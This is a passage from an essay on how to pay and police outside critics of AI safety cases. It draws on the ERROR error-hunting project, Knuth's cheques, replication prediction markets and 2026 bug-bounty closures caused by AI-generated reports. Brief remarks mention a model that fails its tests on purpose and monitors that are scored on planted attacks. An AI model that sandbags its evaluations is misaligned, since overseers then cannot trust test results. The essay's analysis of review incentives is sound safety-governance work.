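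The threat is much stronger in the game because carelessness there always makes the developers in the bottom row unsafe. In the example, most safety cases have no Grade A flaw to miss, so a lazy reviewer will usually face no consequences.

A sensible contract therefore has three parts. The reviewer receives the reading fee after showing that they did the work, and earns the usual bounties for any flaws they find. They lose the fee if they miss a serious flaw in a part of the case they agreed to examine and it is clear from their records that they never properly examined that part. Checking the records protects careful reviewers, who would otherwise lose their fee through bad luck in about one case in fifteen. Bova found that a large enough penalty for negligent auditors can eliminate careless work, but warned that if careful auditors also risked a large fine, they might all refuse the job.

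### Checking the work when no flaw turns up

The checks don't have to be perfect if the fee is large enough. Suppose they catch three out of four reviewers who stop after the first week. A fee of $70,000 is then just enough for the full review to match the $24,000 expected profit from cheating. If the checks catch only half of them, the fee has to be $105,000, so better checks can save the organiser a lot of money.

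The simplest check is a record of the search. The people who reviewed DeepMind's safety case could have handed in their working notes even if the case had been sound. Reviewers who report no flaws should list the steps they examined, the objections they tried and why each one failed. If they ran experiments, they should also give the organiser the logs, including those of unsuccessful attempts.

Written records are easier to fake now that a language model can produce forty pages of plausible objections and replies in minutes. The organiser could pick one step of the argument at random and ask the reviewer to explain, in conversation, the step and the best objection to it. A reviewer who spent three months on the case should find this easy.

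A second check is to have two people review the same part independently. If one reports ten minor flaws and the other finds six of them, the second reviewer's detection rate for flaws of that kind is probably around 60%. If the second reviewer finds only one, the organiser should ask how they spent their time. The comparison overstates both reviewers' detection rates when most of the flaws are obvious, and it requires an extra fee, so the organiser might use it on only a random sample of reviews. The organiser could also plant known flaws and see who reports them.

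Bova likewise suggests that when there have been no serious incidents, regulators could judge auditors by how well they spot small departures from safety standards. This works only if the methods that catch small problems overlap with those that catch big ones. A reviewer might be very good at finding inconsistent wording but very bad at recognising that a model could have failed its tests on purpose. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) lets the detection rate vary with the severity of the danger, which is more realistic than a single figure of 60%. An organiser should at least score reviewers separately on evidence, inferences and wording.

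The organiser also has to be careful about whom it rehires. Bova points out that a reputation system can act as a bounty if auditors get high ratings for catching unsafe behaviour and need those ratings to win work. Paying everyone the same fee but rehiring whoever reported the most flaws would have the same effect, and it would drive away reviewers who had done thorough work on sound cases. The organiser should base rehiring on the records and the random checks, and treat a well-documented search that finds nothing as good work.

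## What science has learned from paying for error-hunting and replication

Since February 2024, a project called ERROR (Estimating the Reliability and Robustness of Research) has paid experts a fee to check influential published papers, mostly in psychology, with larger bonuses for worse errors. The psychologists Malte Elson and Ian Hussey of the University of Bern lead it with Ruben Arslan, who was the arbiter in the Red Team Challenge.

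Elson illustrates the need for the project with a 2010 paper by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, which influenced austerity policies in Europe. Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* (2024) recounts that three years later a doctoral student, Thomas Herndon, tried to reproduce its results for a class assignment and found that a key calculation covered only 15 of the 20 countries it should have. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the errors but stood by their overall conclusion. Herndon was not paid to check the paper, and he might never have done so if he had been given a different assignment.

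### How ERROR pays and judges

The University of Bern gave the project 250,000 Swiss francs (about $289,000) to last until January 2028. The organisers planned to review 100 papers, which comes to 2,500 francs per paper.

A reviewer earns up to 1,000 francs for checking a paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs depending on how serious the errors are. The Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP reports a minimum of $285 for a reviewer who finds nothing. The paper's authors get 250 francs for answering questions and supplying their data, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none.

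At the full fee, a review that finds nothing costs 1,500 francs. One that earns the largest bonus costs 3,750, since the authors lose their second payment. Across 100 papers, the budget could cover 44 maximum bonuses if the other 56 reviews found nothing, but that would leave almost no money to run the project.

ERROR picks papers by their citations or other signs of importance, asks the authors for permission, finds a reviewer, and passes questions between the reviewer and the authors. The reviewer writes a report, and the authors can reply. According to the University of Bern's *ERROR* page, the project then acts as "arbiter of the severity" of the findings. It publishes the report, any reply and its decision, so readers can judge the severity for themselves.

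The grades depend mainly on how an error affects the paper's conclusions. A minor error has little effect. A moderate error affects many of the reported results but not the core conclusions, and a major error affects a core conclusion. ERROR recommends that authors ask the journal to correct moderate and major errors. It can't make the journal publish a correction, but authors who take part commit to appropriate action.

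An ERROR reviewer found a few participant numbers that appeared twice in the data for a paper on emotional well-being during the pandemic. The authors replied that these were different people who happened to share a number. The *Error report for Lades et al. (2020)* explains that ERROR did not need to decide whether this was true, because the published analysis had not treated them as different people. ERROR asked for corrected figures and said the correction would probably have a very small effect. An adjudicator of safety claims could often do the same, because if a developer answers an objection with a fact that its own analysis ignored, the analysis still needs fixing.

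### What the reviewers found

Five of the published verdicts show the range.

| Paper | Verdict | Main problems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wessel (2018), on measuring inhibition | Minor | Miscopied values, overlooked studies, a coding mistake in a figure | Journal editor saw no need for a correction |
| Hehman and colleagues (2018), on police killings | Major | The model did not properly account for the Black share of the population | ERROR recommended a correction |
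| Lades and colleagues (2020), on pandemic well-being | Moderate | Analyses ignored repeated answers from the same people | ERROR recommended a correction |
| Cikara and colleagues (2014) | Minor | Broken code, rounding and reporting slips | An author agreed to post cleaned data and working code |
| Joel and colleagues (2017), on romantic attraction | Minor | Transcription slips, some optimistic estimates | No correction recommended |

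The paper on police killings reported that white residents' implicit prejudices and stereotypes predicted disproportionate use of lethal force against Black people, even after accounting for demographics. The researchers had measured disproportion by subtracting the Black share of the population from the Black share of people killed by police. This measure still partly depends on a region's demographics. Suppose that in two regions the Black share of people killed is twice the Black share of the population. If the population share is 5% in the first region and 30% in the second, the differences are 5 and 30 percentage points, so the second region scores six times as high even though the disproportion is the same.

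With a model that handled this better, the link between racial prejudice and killings was no longer statistically significant. The link between killings and a stereotype associating Black people with weapons remained significant, according to the *Error report for Hehman et al. (2018)*. This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to pay for flaws in safety arguments, because the error was in the step from the evidence to the conclusion, not in the data or a mistyped number. An undercutting defeater attacks that same step.

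ERROR called this a major error, but under the pay schedule used earlier it would probably be a Grade B, because the authors could keep a narrower claim. In a scientific paper, "major" means that a stated conclusion is wrong. A safety case also supports a decision, which may still be justified if one conclusion is wrong.

In the main text of the pandemic paper, 11 of the 42 statistically significant results stopped being significant after a correction for multiple testing (a stricter standard, used because some of many tests will succeed by luck). The paper gave the impression that it had already applied this correction, but it had done so only in the supplementary material. ERROR judged that the main conclusions still held. A critic paid per error could have claimed payment for 11 errors, even though one misleading sentence caused the whole problem.

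The paper on romantic attraction used machine learning to predict who would be attracted to whom. The reviewer, Florian Pargent, argued that its first set of results overstated how well the predictions worked, which could have been a serious problem. But the researchers had also tested their models on a separate group of people, and the *Error report for Joel et al. (2017)* credits this second test with protecting the conclusions. A safety case could similarly hold up despite a flawed test if it also included a good one that did not share the flaw.

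A review can be useful even when it finds only minor errors. About a year before the verdict on Cikara et al. (2014), the paper's code would not run, and the reviewer had to repair it to reproduce the main results. The *Error report for Cikara et al. (2014)* notes that clean, working code is now openly available, so the next person to check the paper can start from there.

A review that finds no errors affecting a paper's results can still miss mistakes, as happened with Jan Wessel's paper, the first whose review ERROR completed. Russell Poldrack of Stanford checked 10% of the studies in the paper's literature survey and found some errors, none of which affected the results. Wessel then had his trainees recheck all of the studies. *Bounty hunting for blunders* (The Transmitter, 2024) reports that they found more mistakes and made some new ones. Wessel calculated a 52% chance that he and a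 trainee had both made the same error without noticing. Nature reports that, in a simulation he ran, there was a 96% chance that at least one error of any kind remained in the data.

A bounty for any error would almost always pay out on a document of that size, and we would learn very little from it because we already know that large datasets contain mistakes. Large payments are worthwhile only for errors that affect the conclusion.

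### Authors who say no and reviewers who are hard to find

By August 2024, ERROR had selected 134 papers, 17 of which had authors who had agreed to take part. Many other authors never answered. Some had lost their data, and others said they could not legally share it.

That is about one in eight, and the authors who accept probably differ from those who don't. Authors with tidy files and a clear conscience have the least to fear from a reviewer. The error rate among ERROR's papers may therefore be lower than in psychology as a whole, which is a problem because the project aims partly to estimate how common errors are. Wessel offered a paper he wrote alone, partly so that a former student without a permanent job would not have to share the blame.

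Elson defends the rule in *The ERROR project* (2025), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. Data and code are often unavailable without the authors' help, and he thinks researchers would find the project hard to tolerate if it examined their work without asking them. These are fair reasons for psychologists, who are mostly individuals with careers to protect, but they don't justify letting an AI developer choose which of its published safety claims outsiders may examine. If the developer wants people to rely on a claim, it should agree to outside examination when it publishes the claim.

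ERROR has also been much slower than planned. To reach 100 papers, it needed to publish a review about every two weeks. By June 2024, it had finished one, with twelve under way. In July 2025, Elson counted four. At that rate, it would finish about eleven before its funding ends, and even if all eleven earned the maximum bonus, they would cost only about 41,000 of its 250,000 francs. Some of the rest presumably pays for running the project, but ERROR was plainly shorter of people than of money for reviews.

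In April 2026 the journal Science reported that ERROR still could not find enough reviewers and would publish their reviews in a new journal as an added reward. The shortage has at least four possible causes, which call for different remedies.

**Low pay** is the easiest to check. The full fee is worth about $1,150, which pays for less than eight hours at $150 an hour, the rate assumed earlier for someone able to review a safety case. For a postdoctoral researcher earning $58,000 a year, it is about a week's salary. Wessel thought $1,000 would be enough to get a postdoc to hunt for a bug in a leading journal's paper. So the fee is reasonable for junior researchers but nearly token for senior ones. Poldrack, who is senior, said he took part because it "sounded fun".

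**Lack of time** would still be a problem even if the fee rose. A professor on a fixed salary usually can't give up a week of teaching for 1,000 francs, or even 3,000. Poldrack pointed out that journals already struggle to find people for ordinary peer review, which involves much less checking. ERROR's reviewers must have no conflict of interest with the authors, and they may need to know more about the methods than the authors do, because they have to judge which kinds of error are likely. Few people meet both conditions. Hussey has been teaching a master's course on error detection at Bern to train more reviewers.

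**Fear of giving offence** most affects the people who are most attracted by the pay. Hussey told Nature that qualified reviewers are often doctoral students or postdocs, who could damage their prospects by criticising an established researcher. Asking authors for permission helps, because an author who has agreed to a review is less likely to resent the reviewer, but it doesn't help if the reviewer finds something awful. The problem is worse in AI safety, because a young critic may one day want a job at one of the few companies whose work they would be criticising.

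The new journal addresses **weak career credit** by publishing reviews that researchers can list on job applications, though hiring committees may not value them much. It won't give researchers more time to write reviews, and it could make them more afraid to criticize others' work because their names will be more prominently attached to the criticism.

We can't tell from the evidence which of these matters most, because ERROR has not published a comparison of reviewers offered different fees, or of named and anonymous ones. It could easily test the effect of fees by offering half of its candidates 1,000 francs and half 3,000, then counting how many accept. If tripling the fee made no difference, that would be useful to know before anyone set up a larger scheme on the assumption that low pay was the problem.

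It is also not yet clear whether paid error-hunting is worth its cost. In *ERЯOR*, the abstract of a 2026 talk, Elson and colleagues still list estimating a benefit-cost ratio among the project's goals. They would have to compare the project's running costs with the grants that funders award based on wrong papers, and with the better projects those grants could have funded. Most of the benefit may come from finding errors in a few papers like Reinhart and Rogoff's, so even a sample of 100 reviews could include none of them.

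### Smaller schemes

Some researchers have put bounties on their own work. Arslan, in *Bug Bounty Program*, sets out a tariff that he started before ERROR existed, with a budget of €2,500 from a fellowship. A typo earns a beer. A coding error that changes a number in the paper earns €50, one that changes a conclusion earns €200, and one that changes the main conclusion in the abstract earns €400. He pays more for errors in drafts than in published papers, because drafts are easier to fix. Nobody can claim more than five items, which he says makes €760 the most that one person can earn. (The five most expensive items on his list seem to add up to €770, so the page may contain a bug.)

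He deliberately pays less for errors that people might argue about. Someone who shows that a better statistical model would change a conclusion gets €100, half as much as someone who reaches the same result by finding a coding error. This is meant to prevent long disputes by giving both sides less to gain from them. That is sensible for one man with €2,500, but a safety bounty that copied it would pay less for the objections it most needs, including the kind that overturned half of the police killings paper.

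Donald Knuth, the computer scientist who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, has run the most famous scheme of this kind for decades. He pays $2.56 to the first person to find an error in one of his books, because 256 cents is "one hexadecimal dollar". For bugs in his typesetting program, TeX, the reward doubled each year until he froze it at $327.68. By October 2001 he had written more than 2,000 cheques, averaging over $8 each, and many recipients framed them. Cheque fraud led him to switch in 2008 to certificates of deposit at the imaginary Bank of San Serriffe, and people kept reporting errors to him.

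Readers who find errors in Knuth's books value his recognition more than the $2.56 he sends them. The reward works because they admire him and because he concedes mistakes promptly and in public. A large AI company couldn't expect the same response if it sent its critics $2.56, but it could concede mistakes just as promptly without spending anything.

The Red Team Challenge, which found 18 critical issues in one manuscript, also paid each of its five reviewers $200 before any findings. With the $660 that went to charity, it cost $1,660, or about $92 per issue. The charity payments gave the reviewers little selfish reason to exaggerate, but also little reason to keep going once they had earned their $200. The reviewers therefore probably filed so many reports more out of interest in the experiment than because of its incentives.

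| Scheme | For looking | For finding something | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERROR | Up to 1,000 francs | Up to 2,500 francs | The project |
| Arslan's bounties | Nothing | A beer to €400 | Arslan |
| Knuth's cheques | Nothing | $2.56 for a book error, up to $327.68 for TeX | Knuth |
| Red Team Challenge | $200 | $10 to $100, to charity | An outside arbiter |

These four schemes are not independent evidence, because Arslan helps run one, judged another and paid for a third. In all four, authors wanted criticism, or at least agreed to it, and could usually fix a mistake without losing much money.

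It may be cheaper to catch many of these errors before anyone offers a bounty. In a post announcing his scheme, published by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development (2018), Arslan noted that a co-author had independently repeated the central analyses of only one of his papers, which was also the only one he had not yet had to correct. He thought this was probably a coincidence, and one paper can't show otherwise. But a developer that has a second team rerun its tests before publishing will at least avoid paying outsiders to find spreadsheet errors.

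### Betting on whether a result will hold up

All of these schemes pay someone to read the original work. Another way to check a result is to replicate it by running the study again with new participants. Replications are expensive, so economists and psychologists have tried asking researchers to bet on the outcomes.

In a replication market, a share pays $1 if the new study finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original, and nothing if it doesn't. If the share trades at 60 cents, traders as a group put the chance of success at roughly 60%. Suppose a psychologist thinks the original sample was far too small and puts the chance at 40%. She can buy shares that pay $1 if the replication fails, which start at 40 cents.

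She buys 50 of them. Her buying pushes their price up from 40 to 50 cents, so she pays about 45 cents each, or $22.50 in total. If the replication fails, she collects $50 and makes $27.50. If it succeeds, she loses her $22.50. By her own estimate, her expected profit is

0.6 × $27.50 − 0.4 × $22.50 = $7.50.

The market's estimate of the chance of success has fallen from 60% to 50%. She has told everyone what she thinks of the paper without anyone having to judge her reasons, which the new study will test.

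*Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (Dreber et al., 2015) reports on markets where participants bet on whether psychology studies would replicate. If a price above 50 cents counts as a prediction of success, the markets correctly predicted the outcomes of 71% of 41 replications, compared with 58% for a survey of the participants before trading. The markets' accuracy is less impressive given that fewer than two in five studies in the wider replication project succeeded, so predicting failure every time would have been right more than 60% of the time.

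Prediction markets on replication performed best in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science between 2010 and 2015*, by Colin Camerer and colleagues (2018). Thirteen of the 21 replications succeeded, or 62%, close to the 63% implied by the average market price. The markets correctly predicted 18 of the 21 outcomes.

The markets did worse in an earlier project by Camerer and others, *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (2016). Prices implied that about 75% of the 18 experiments would replicate, and 11 (61%) did. The markets predicted 11 results correctly, as many as someone would have by predicting that every experiment would replicate. In *Predicting replication outcomes in the Many Labs 2 study* (2019), Eskil Forsell and colleagues found that the markets were 75% accurate for 24 studies.

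*Predicting replicability* (Gordon et al., 2021) pooled these four projects and found that the markets were right for 73% of 103 findings, while surveys of the same researchers were right for 71%. Researchers therefore know something about which results in their field are weak, but a questionnaire can collect most of that knowledge. The extra two percentage points may not be worth the trouble of running a market.

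Markets may be more useful for deciding what to test. Felix Holzmeister and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, had researchers trade on whether 41 experiments would replicate. They then repeated the 12 with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and two chosen at random. Ten of the top 12 replicated, compared with four of the bottom 12. An organisation that wanted to find bad results but could check only a dozen would have done much better by choosing the lowest-priced experiments than by picking at random.

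### What it would take to bet on a safety claim

Traders need a test that settles the bet. "This model is safe" is too vague, because nobody could say when the shares should pay. For the multi-day claim, a share might pay $1 if a named version of the model, tested by an independent laboratory, finishes at least one of ten listed tasks without help, with five days allowed for each.

The price would then be a forecast of that test. If the ten tasks don't resemble real work, even a price that implies near-certainty is no evidence of whether the model can do real work, and the undercutting defeater remains unanswered. Replication markets have a milder version of the same problem, since a flawed experiment can still replicate. Repeating the study of police killings with new data and the same faulty model might have produced the same faulty result.

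A claim that the chance of catastrophe is below 0.1% is even harder to bet on. A share that pays $1 after a catastrophe would be worth less than a tenth of a cent if the claim were true, and about one cent if the real chance were 1%. Few traders would tie up their money to correct such a small difference, and the winners might be unable to collect after a catastrophe. Traders would have to bet on smaller, earlier events, such as whether a monitoring system catches at least 99 of 100 planted attacks.

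The bet also needs a deadline, and someone has to promise to run the test by then. Developers replace models every few months, and if the developer withdraws the model or the laboratory loses access to it before the test, the organiser would have to cancel the trades and return the money. A trader who had correctly spotted a flaw would then earn nothing. A developer that saw the price moving against it could withdraw the model or cut off access to force this. The organiser should secure the model, the money and the laboratory's time before trading opens.

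No trader should be able to influence the result. The laboratory's staff have to stay out of the market, since they could decide a close case in favour of their own bets. Whether to exclude the developer's employees is a harder question, because they know the most and their trades would make the price more accurate, but they could also train the model to fail the listed tasks. Keeping the tasks secret until trading closes would limit this, but it would also give outsiders less information. It seems better to exclude the employees and lose their knowledge.

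With those conditions in place, a market could pay challengers without an adjudicator having to value their findings. A challenger who discovers that the model can do the tasks buys shares that pay $1 if it succeeds, then publishes her finding. If the shares cost her 20 cents on average, she makes 80 cents on each. To recover $96,000 worth of work, she needs to buy 120,000 shares for $24,000, and other people must be willing to lose $96,000 on the other side of the trade. Research markets have run on small sums supplied by their organisers, which are enough to collect opinions that people already hold but not to pay for four months of searching.

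Prices also don't show which test or inference traders doubt. If shares in the developer's claim fall from 90 cents to 50, the developer learns only that some people have doubts. An organiser with ten possible tests and money for three could still use prices, or a survey, to choose among them. The organiser should pick at least one of the three at random, as Holzmeister and colleagues did with two of their experiments, so that traders have a reason to be honest about all ten.

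## Keeping out trivial, inflated and machine-written submissions

Suppose a bounty pays $500 for every trivial flaw that the adjudicator accepts and $25,000 for every material one. Someone who spends 40 hours finding 40 trivial flaws, such as unclear labels and rounding errors, earns $20,000, or $500 an hour. Someone who spends 300 hours finding one material flaw, which may be a reason not to release the model, earns about $83 an hour. Anyone who needs the money will look for trivial flaws, and the organiser will also have to pay somebody to judge each one.

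Defeater inflation occurs when challengers submit many trivial, split or overstated flaws because each one earns a reward. For example, a developer might claim that a model cannot complete multi-day tasks unaided. A challenger could split the objection that the test tasks are unrealistic into thirty submissions, one for each task. They could present a missing error bar as a reason to reject the whole safety case. They could fault the developer for not proving that no prompt will ever make the model succeed, which nobody could prove about any model. Or they could submit a reworded doubt from the developer's own limitations section.

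Language models make it very easy to produce trivial or inflated submissions. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes people using them to rewrite old software vulnerabilities as new ones and to inflate minor issues. Judges could once treat a clear, well-organised report as a sign of careful work, but a model can now write one about a flaw that doesn't exist.

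### How software bounties coped in 2026

The best-known project affected by such submissions is curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data. In January 2026, its security team received seven reports in sixteen hours, as its lead developer wrote in Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026*. Some described real bugs and took a good while to deal with, but none was a vulnerability.

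Curl stopped paying for reports at the end of that month. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". It still wanted valid reports. It moved reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, decided this was a mistake and moved it back in February, according to daniel.haxx.se's *curl security moves again* (2026).

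Others had similar trouble. The platform Bugcrowd reported that its queue grew by 334% in three weeks (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, 2026). Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, suspended payments because of illegitimate AI-generated reports, but still credits people who send valid reports (heise online, *Due to AI*).

On 1 October, Google's open-source bounty programme stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* reports that Google blamed a "significant rise in automated submissions, the vast majority of which are not valid". The programme still accepts reports about Google's software supply chain, and the company has promised an update in early 2027. Google had stopped accepting AI-generated submissions to the programme earlier in the year, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty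 Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. That ban evidently wasn't enough, perhaps because it is hard to enforce.

The Internet Bug Bounty, which HackerOne runs for open-source projects, closed for a different reason. It spent 80% of its rewards on finding flaws and 20% on fixing them. HackerOne paused new submissions on 27 March, saying that AI-assisted research had upset the balance between finding flaws and being able to fix them. Node.js, which had relied on this money for its rewards since 2016, then stopped paying too. Its *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* attributes this to the lost money, not to bad reports. Mozilla's web bounty has been closed to new submissions since 11 September, and its page gives no reason. The closures in 2026 therefore should not all be attributed to spam.

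### Bad reports, and good ones that nobody has time to answer

A filter can screen out false reports, but it can't help a team that receives more valid reports than it can fix. Whether a filter would help therefore depends on which problem a bounty has, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed.

In March, volunteers told Axios that AI-written reports without specific details were flooding their inboxes (*AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026). That same month, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain the Linux kernel, said that AI submissions had changed from junk to "real reports". *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites him and also follows what happened at curl. The share of curl's reports that described confirmed vulnerabilities rose from below 5% when the bounty ended to about 16% by April. By October, Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, was describing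 the challenge as "high volume, high quality".

The reports curl received improved after it stopped paying for them, and ending payment may have helped. Google, which still paid, was complaining about invalid reports in the same month that Stenberg was praising the ones sent to curl. But AI tools were improving quickly over the same period, and curl and Google maintain different software, so the comparison doesn't show how much the money mattered.

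Liu and colleagues also examined 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects between January 2024 and September 2026. They used language models to label the reports and had people check the disagreements. AI involvement was visible in 0.7% of reports in 2024 and 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. The reports came from public issue trackers, not bounty queues, so they provide little evidence about the effect of rewards.

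Maintainers confirmed a rising share of the AI-involved reports that received a clear verdict, with an increase of about five percentage points a quarter. However, the share of AI-involved reports without a clear verdict also rose, from 43% in 2024 to 52% in 2026. Some of the improvement could therefore come from maintainers ruling on the easy reports and leaving the rest. When AI itself had found the bug, 62% of reports had no clear verdict. Of 160 such reports that projects closed within 90 days, 96 had no clear verdict, and 71 of those had no follow-up comments.

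The organiser of a safety bounty should publish how many submissions are waiting and for how long, because challengers can easily mistake silence for rejection. If the organiser is overloaded because most submissions are false, the scheme needs better filters. But if a developer can't keep up with valid material flaws, its safety case has serious problems, and it should stop relying on the claim until it has answered them. It should also keep the bounty open, since closing it would only stop people from reporting more flaws.

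To make valid flaws easier to answer, the organiser could ask each challenger to name the new test or narrower claim that would settle the objection, and pay a little extra for a good suggestion. The Internet Bug Bounty's 20% for repairs had a similar purpose, though it evidently wasn't enough for repairs to keep up with reports.

### Paying nothing for small flaws

The pay schedule used earlier offers credit but no money for Grade C flaws, which affect only wording or documentation. This removes the $500 payments, but it also gives challengers a reason to call every Grade C flaw a Grade B. Suppose someone submits the same 40 trivial flaws as Grade B, and the adjudicator wrongly accepts 2% of them. The expected payment is

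40 × 0.02 × $25,000 = $20,000,

exactly what the 40 flaws earned before. So refusing to pay for small flaws works only if adjudicators rarely make mistakes or if a bad submission costs the challenger something.

The same-repair test for duplicates deals with splitting, since it would count all thirty complaints about unrealistic tasks as one flaw. Because small doubts add up, a challenger with ten Grade C flaws should also be able to submit them together as one argument for a Grade B. This would be useful because the challenger would have to explain why the ten matter together.

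The organiser can discourage demands for impossible proof by requiring every submission to describe evidence that would answer it. For example, "Run the test again with a five-day limit" would meet this requirement. A challenger who can't think of any such evidence is probably objecting to a whole method, and the separate rule for those objections should apply.

### Making a bad submission cost something

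A deposit is money that a challenger puts down with a submission and may lose if it fails. Let *R* be the reward, *d* the deposit, *c* the cost of writing the submission and *p* the chance that the adjudicator accepts it. If the challenger loses the deposit whenever the submission fails, their expected profit is

*pR* − (1 − *p*)*d* − *c*.

This is positive, and the flaw is worth submitting, when

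*p* > (*d* + *c*)/(*R* + *d*).

If the reward is $25,000, writing a submission costs $50 and there is no deposit, a challenger can expect to profit from any submission with more than a 0.2% (one in 500) chance of winning. A $1,000 deposit raises that threshold to about 4% (one in 25).

The deposit still works when writing costs almost nothing. If a language model cuts *c* to $1, the minimum chance without a deposit falls to 0.004%, or one in 25,000. With the deposit, it falls only from 4.0% to 3.9%.

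Even careful challengers can have submissions rejected, especially by a strict judge. Oyama and colleagues explain that the platform Cantina therefore refunds deposits on rejected submissions made in good faith and keeps them only for spam and low-effort AI reports. If *q* is the chance that a rejected submission loses its deposit, *d* in the rule becomes *qd*. An honest challenger with a 5% risk of losing the deposit on rejection can submit anything with more than a 0.4% chance of success, while a spammer who always loses the deposit still needs 4%. This helps honest challengers a lot, provided the adjudicator can tell real effort from faked effort.

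The same $1,000 deposit would do much less to discourage inflated Grade A claims. With a $250,000 reward, a claim would be worth submitting even if it had only a 0.4% chance of succeeding. Keeping the minimum chance at 4% would take a deposit of about $10,500, which many good challengers couldn't spare. The organiser could lend them the money, or waive the deposit for anyone it has already commissioned to review the case. It could also take the deposit only after a quick first reading, and only from people who insist on a grade that the first reader thinks is too high.

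Whoever rules on submissions should not keep the forfeited deposits. A developer that kept them would make $100,000 by rejecting a hundred objections. Sending the money to a charity that neither side chose would remove that incentive.

Deposits also encourage challengers to check their own work. Without a deposit, their incentives are misaligned with the organisation's, because checking a report before sending it takes the challenger's time but saves the organisation's. *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Aron Laszka, Mingyi Zhao and Jens Grossklags, 2016) models this problem, including the validation of invalid reports and the expense of processing them.

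To see how a deposit changes this, suppose a challenger has a rough objection with a 10% chance of success. An hour of checking, worth $150, would show whether it is sound. If it is unsound, reading it costs the organiser $600. The challenger's expected profit is as follows.

| | Submit without checking | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| No deposit | $2,450 | $2,345 |
| $1,000 deposit | $1,550 | $2,345 |

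Without a deposit, the challenger does slightly better by skipping the check, because a wrong submission costs them only the $50 spent writing it. A deposit leads them to check, which saves the organiser an average of $540 in reading costs.

### Limits on who may submit and how often

Oyama and colleagues list several other rules that bounty platforms and programmes have adopted, mostly since 2025.

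| Programme | Rule |
|---|---|
| Immunefi | New researchers may send one report every 24 hours until one earns a payment |
| Code4rena | Researchers with a poor record of valid reports face tighter limits |
| Sherlock | Researchers with too few valid reports, or too low a share of them, do not get paid |
| Node.js | New researchers with no track record cannot submit |
| GitHub | Each report needs a working demonstration |

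Of these, a cap seems the easiest to adapt for safety cases. If each challenger could have only three undecided submissions on a case, a weak submission would take up a place that the challenger could have used for a better one. The limit would hardly affect a person who has spent a month on the case, but it would stop a program from submitting 500 objections at once. The organiser could lift the cap for anyone who has had a material flaw accepted. The organiser would also have to check identities, because otherwise the program's owner could open 200 accounts.

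Requiring a track record would do more damage. A new scheme has no records to go by, and the best critic of a biological safety claim may be a virologist who has never entered a bounty. Reputation may also influence the ruling. In *From Reviewers' Lens*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared similar HackerOne reports that received different verdicts and found that people with higher reputations tended to do better in borderline cases. Their evidence may have been better in ways the comparison missed, but an organiser can easily hide the challenger's name until the adjudicator has ruled.

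Requiring a working demonstration suits some flaws but excludes others. GitHub's *Raising the bar* criticizes reports with no proof of concept and theoretical attacks that don't stand up to scrutiny. Organizers of a safety bounty can fairly ask for a demonstration from someone who says a claim is false, but someone who objects to an inference has nothing comparable to demonstrate.

Requiring challengers to demonstrate a flaw can be dangerous. According to Oyama and colleagues, the security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys but received no bounty because the judges wanted proof that would have required an actual attack. The equivalent in AI safety would be requiring someone to build a weapon to prove that a model gives useful help with it.

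### What filtering costs

Each of these rules also deters some people who have something valuable to report. Months before curl ended its bounty, Stenberg acknowledged that just cutting the reward would lose some highly skilled researchers. Oyama and colleagues built a mathematical model to compare such losses with the savings.

In their model, expert researchers and attackers race to find the same severe bugs in a company's software. Researchers earn a bounty for the bugs they find first, and attackers use the ones they find first to do damage. The platform then introduces rules that make taking part more burdensome for researchers but put no extra burden on attackers, who never use the platform. Researchers leave until taking part is worthwhile again for those who remain.

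In the main example, the number of experts falls from about 26 to 9. Each remaining expert searches harder, but total searching falls and attackers win more often. The company also has fewer reports to process. Whether it gains overall depends on its triage burden, which combines the cost of handling a report with the number of reports a given amount of searching produces. The units in this table are arbitrary.

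| Triage burden | Company's cost before the rules | Company's cost after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.1 | 14.3 |
| 0.2 | 14.95 | 15.01 |
| 0.4 | 16.8 | 15.7 |
| 0.8 | 20.5 | 17.2 |

The rules start to save the company money overall at a burden of about 0.21. Below that, they reduce spending on bounties and reading, but the added losses to attackers exceed those savings.

This threshold exists only if the company leaves its bounty unchanged. If it adjusts the bounty after the rules change, it never gains from them in the main example, because it could already have reduced the number of researchers by offering less. The company's loss from the rules also grows with the damage a successful attack causes. With no triage burden, the loss rises from 1.2 to 11 when that damage rises from 30 to 100.

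A platform could easily miss this harm. The researchers who stay face less competition, so each one's chance of finding a given bug first rises by about a third. Their average earnings and success rates look better while attackers find more of the bugs. A safety bounty that reports only the share of submissions it accepts could miss the same harm, so it should also track how many material flaws it receives.

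The model leaves out low-quality reports, an important gap that Oyama and colleagues acknowledge. Every researcher in it is a competent expert, so the rules can only keep out people the company would like to have. In reality the rules also keep out spammers, which is their purpose. The result also depends on how often attackers win the race. With more realistic odds, the threshold falls to between 0.03 and 0.20, and rules that hurt the company in the example would sometimes help it. So the model is good evidence that entry barriers have a hidden drawback, but an organiser can't use it to decide whether a particular barrier is worth having.

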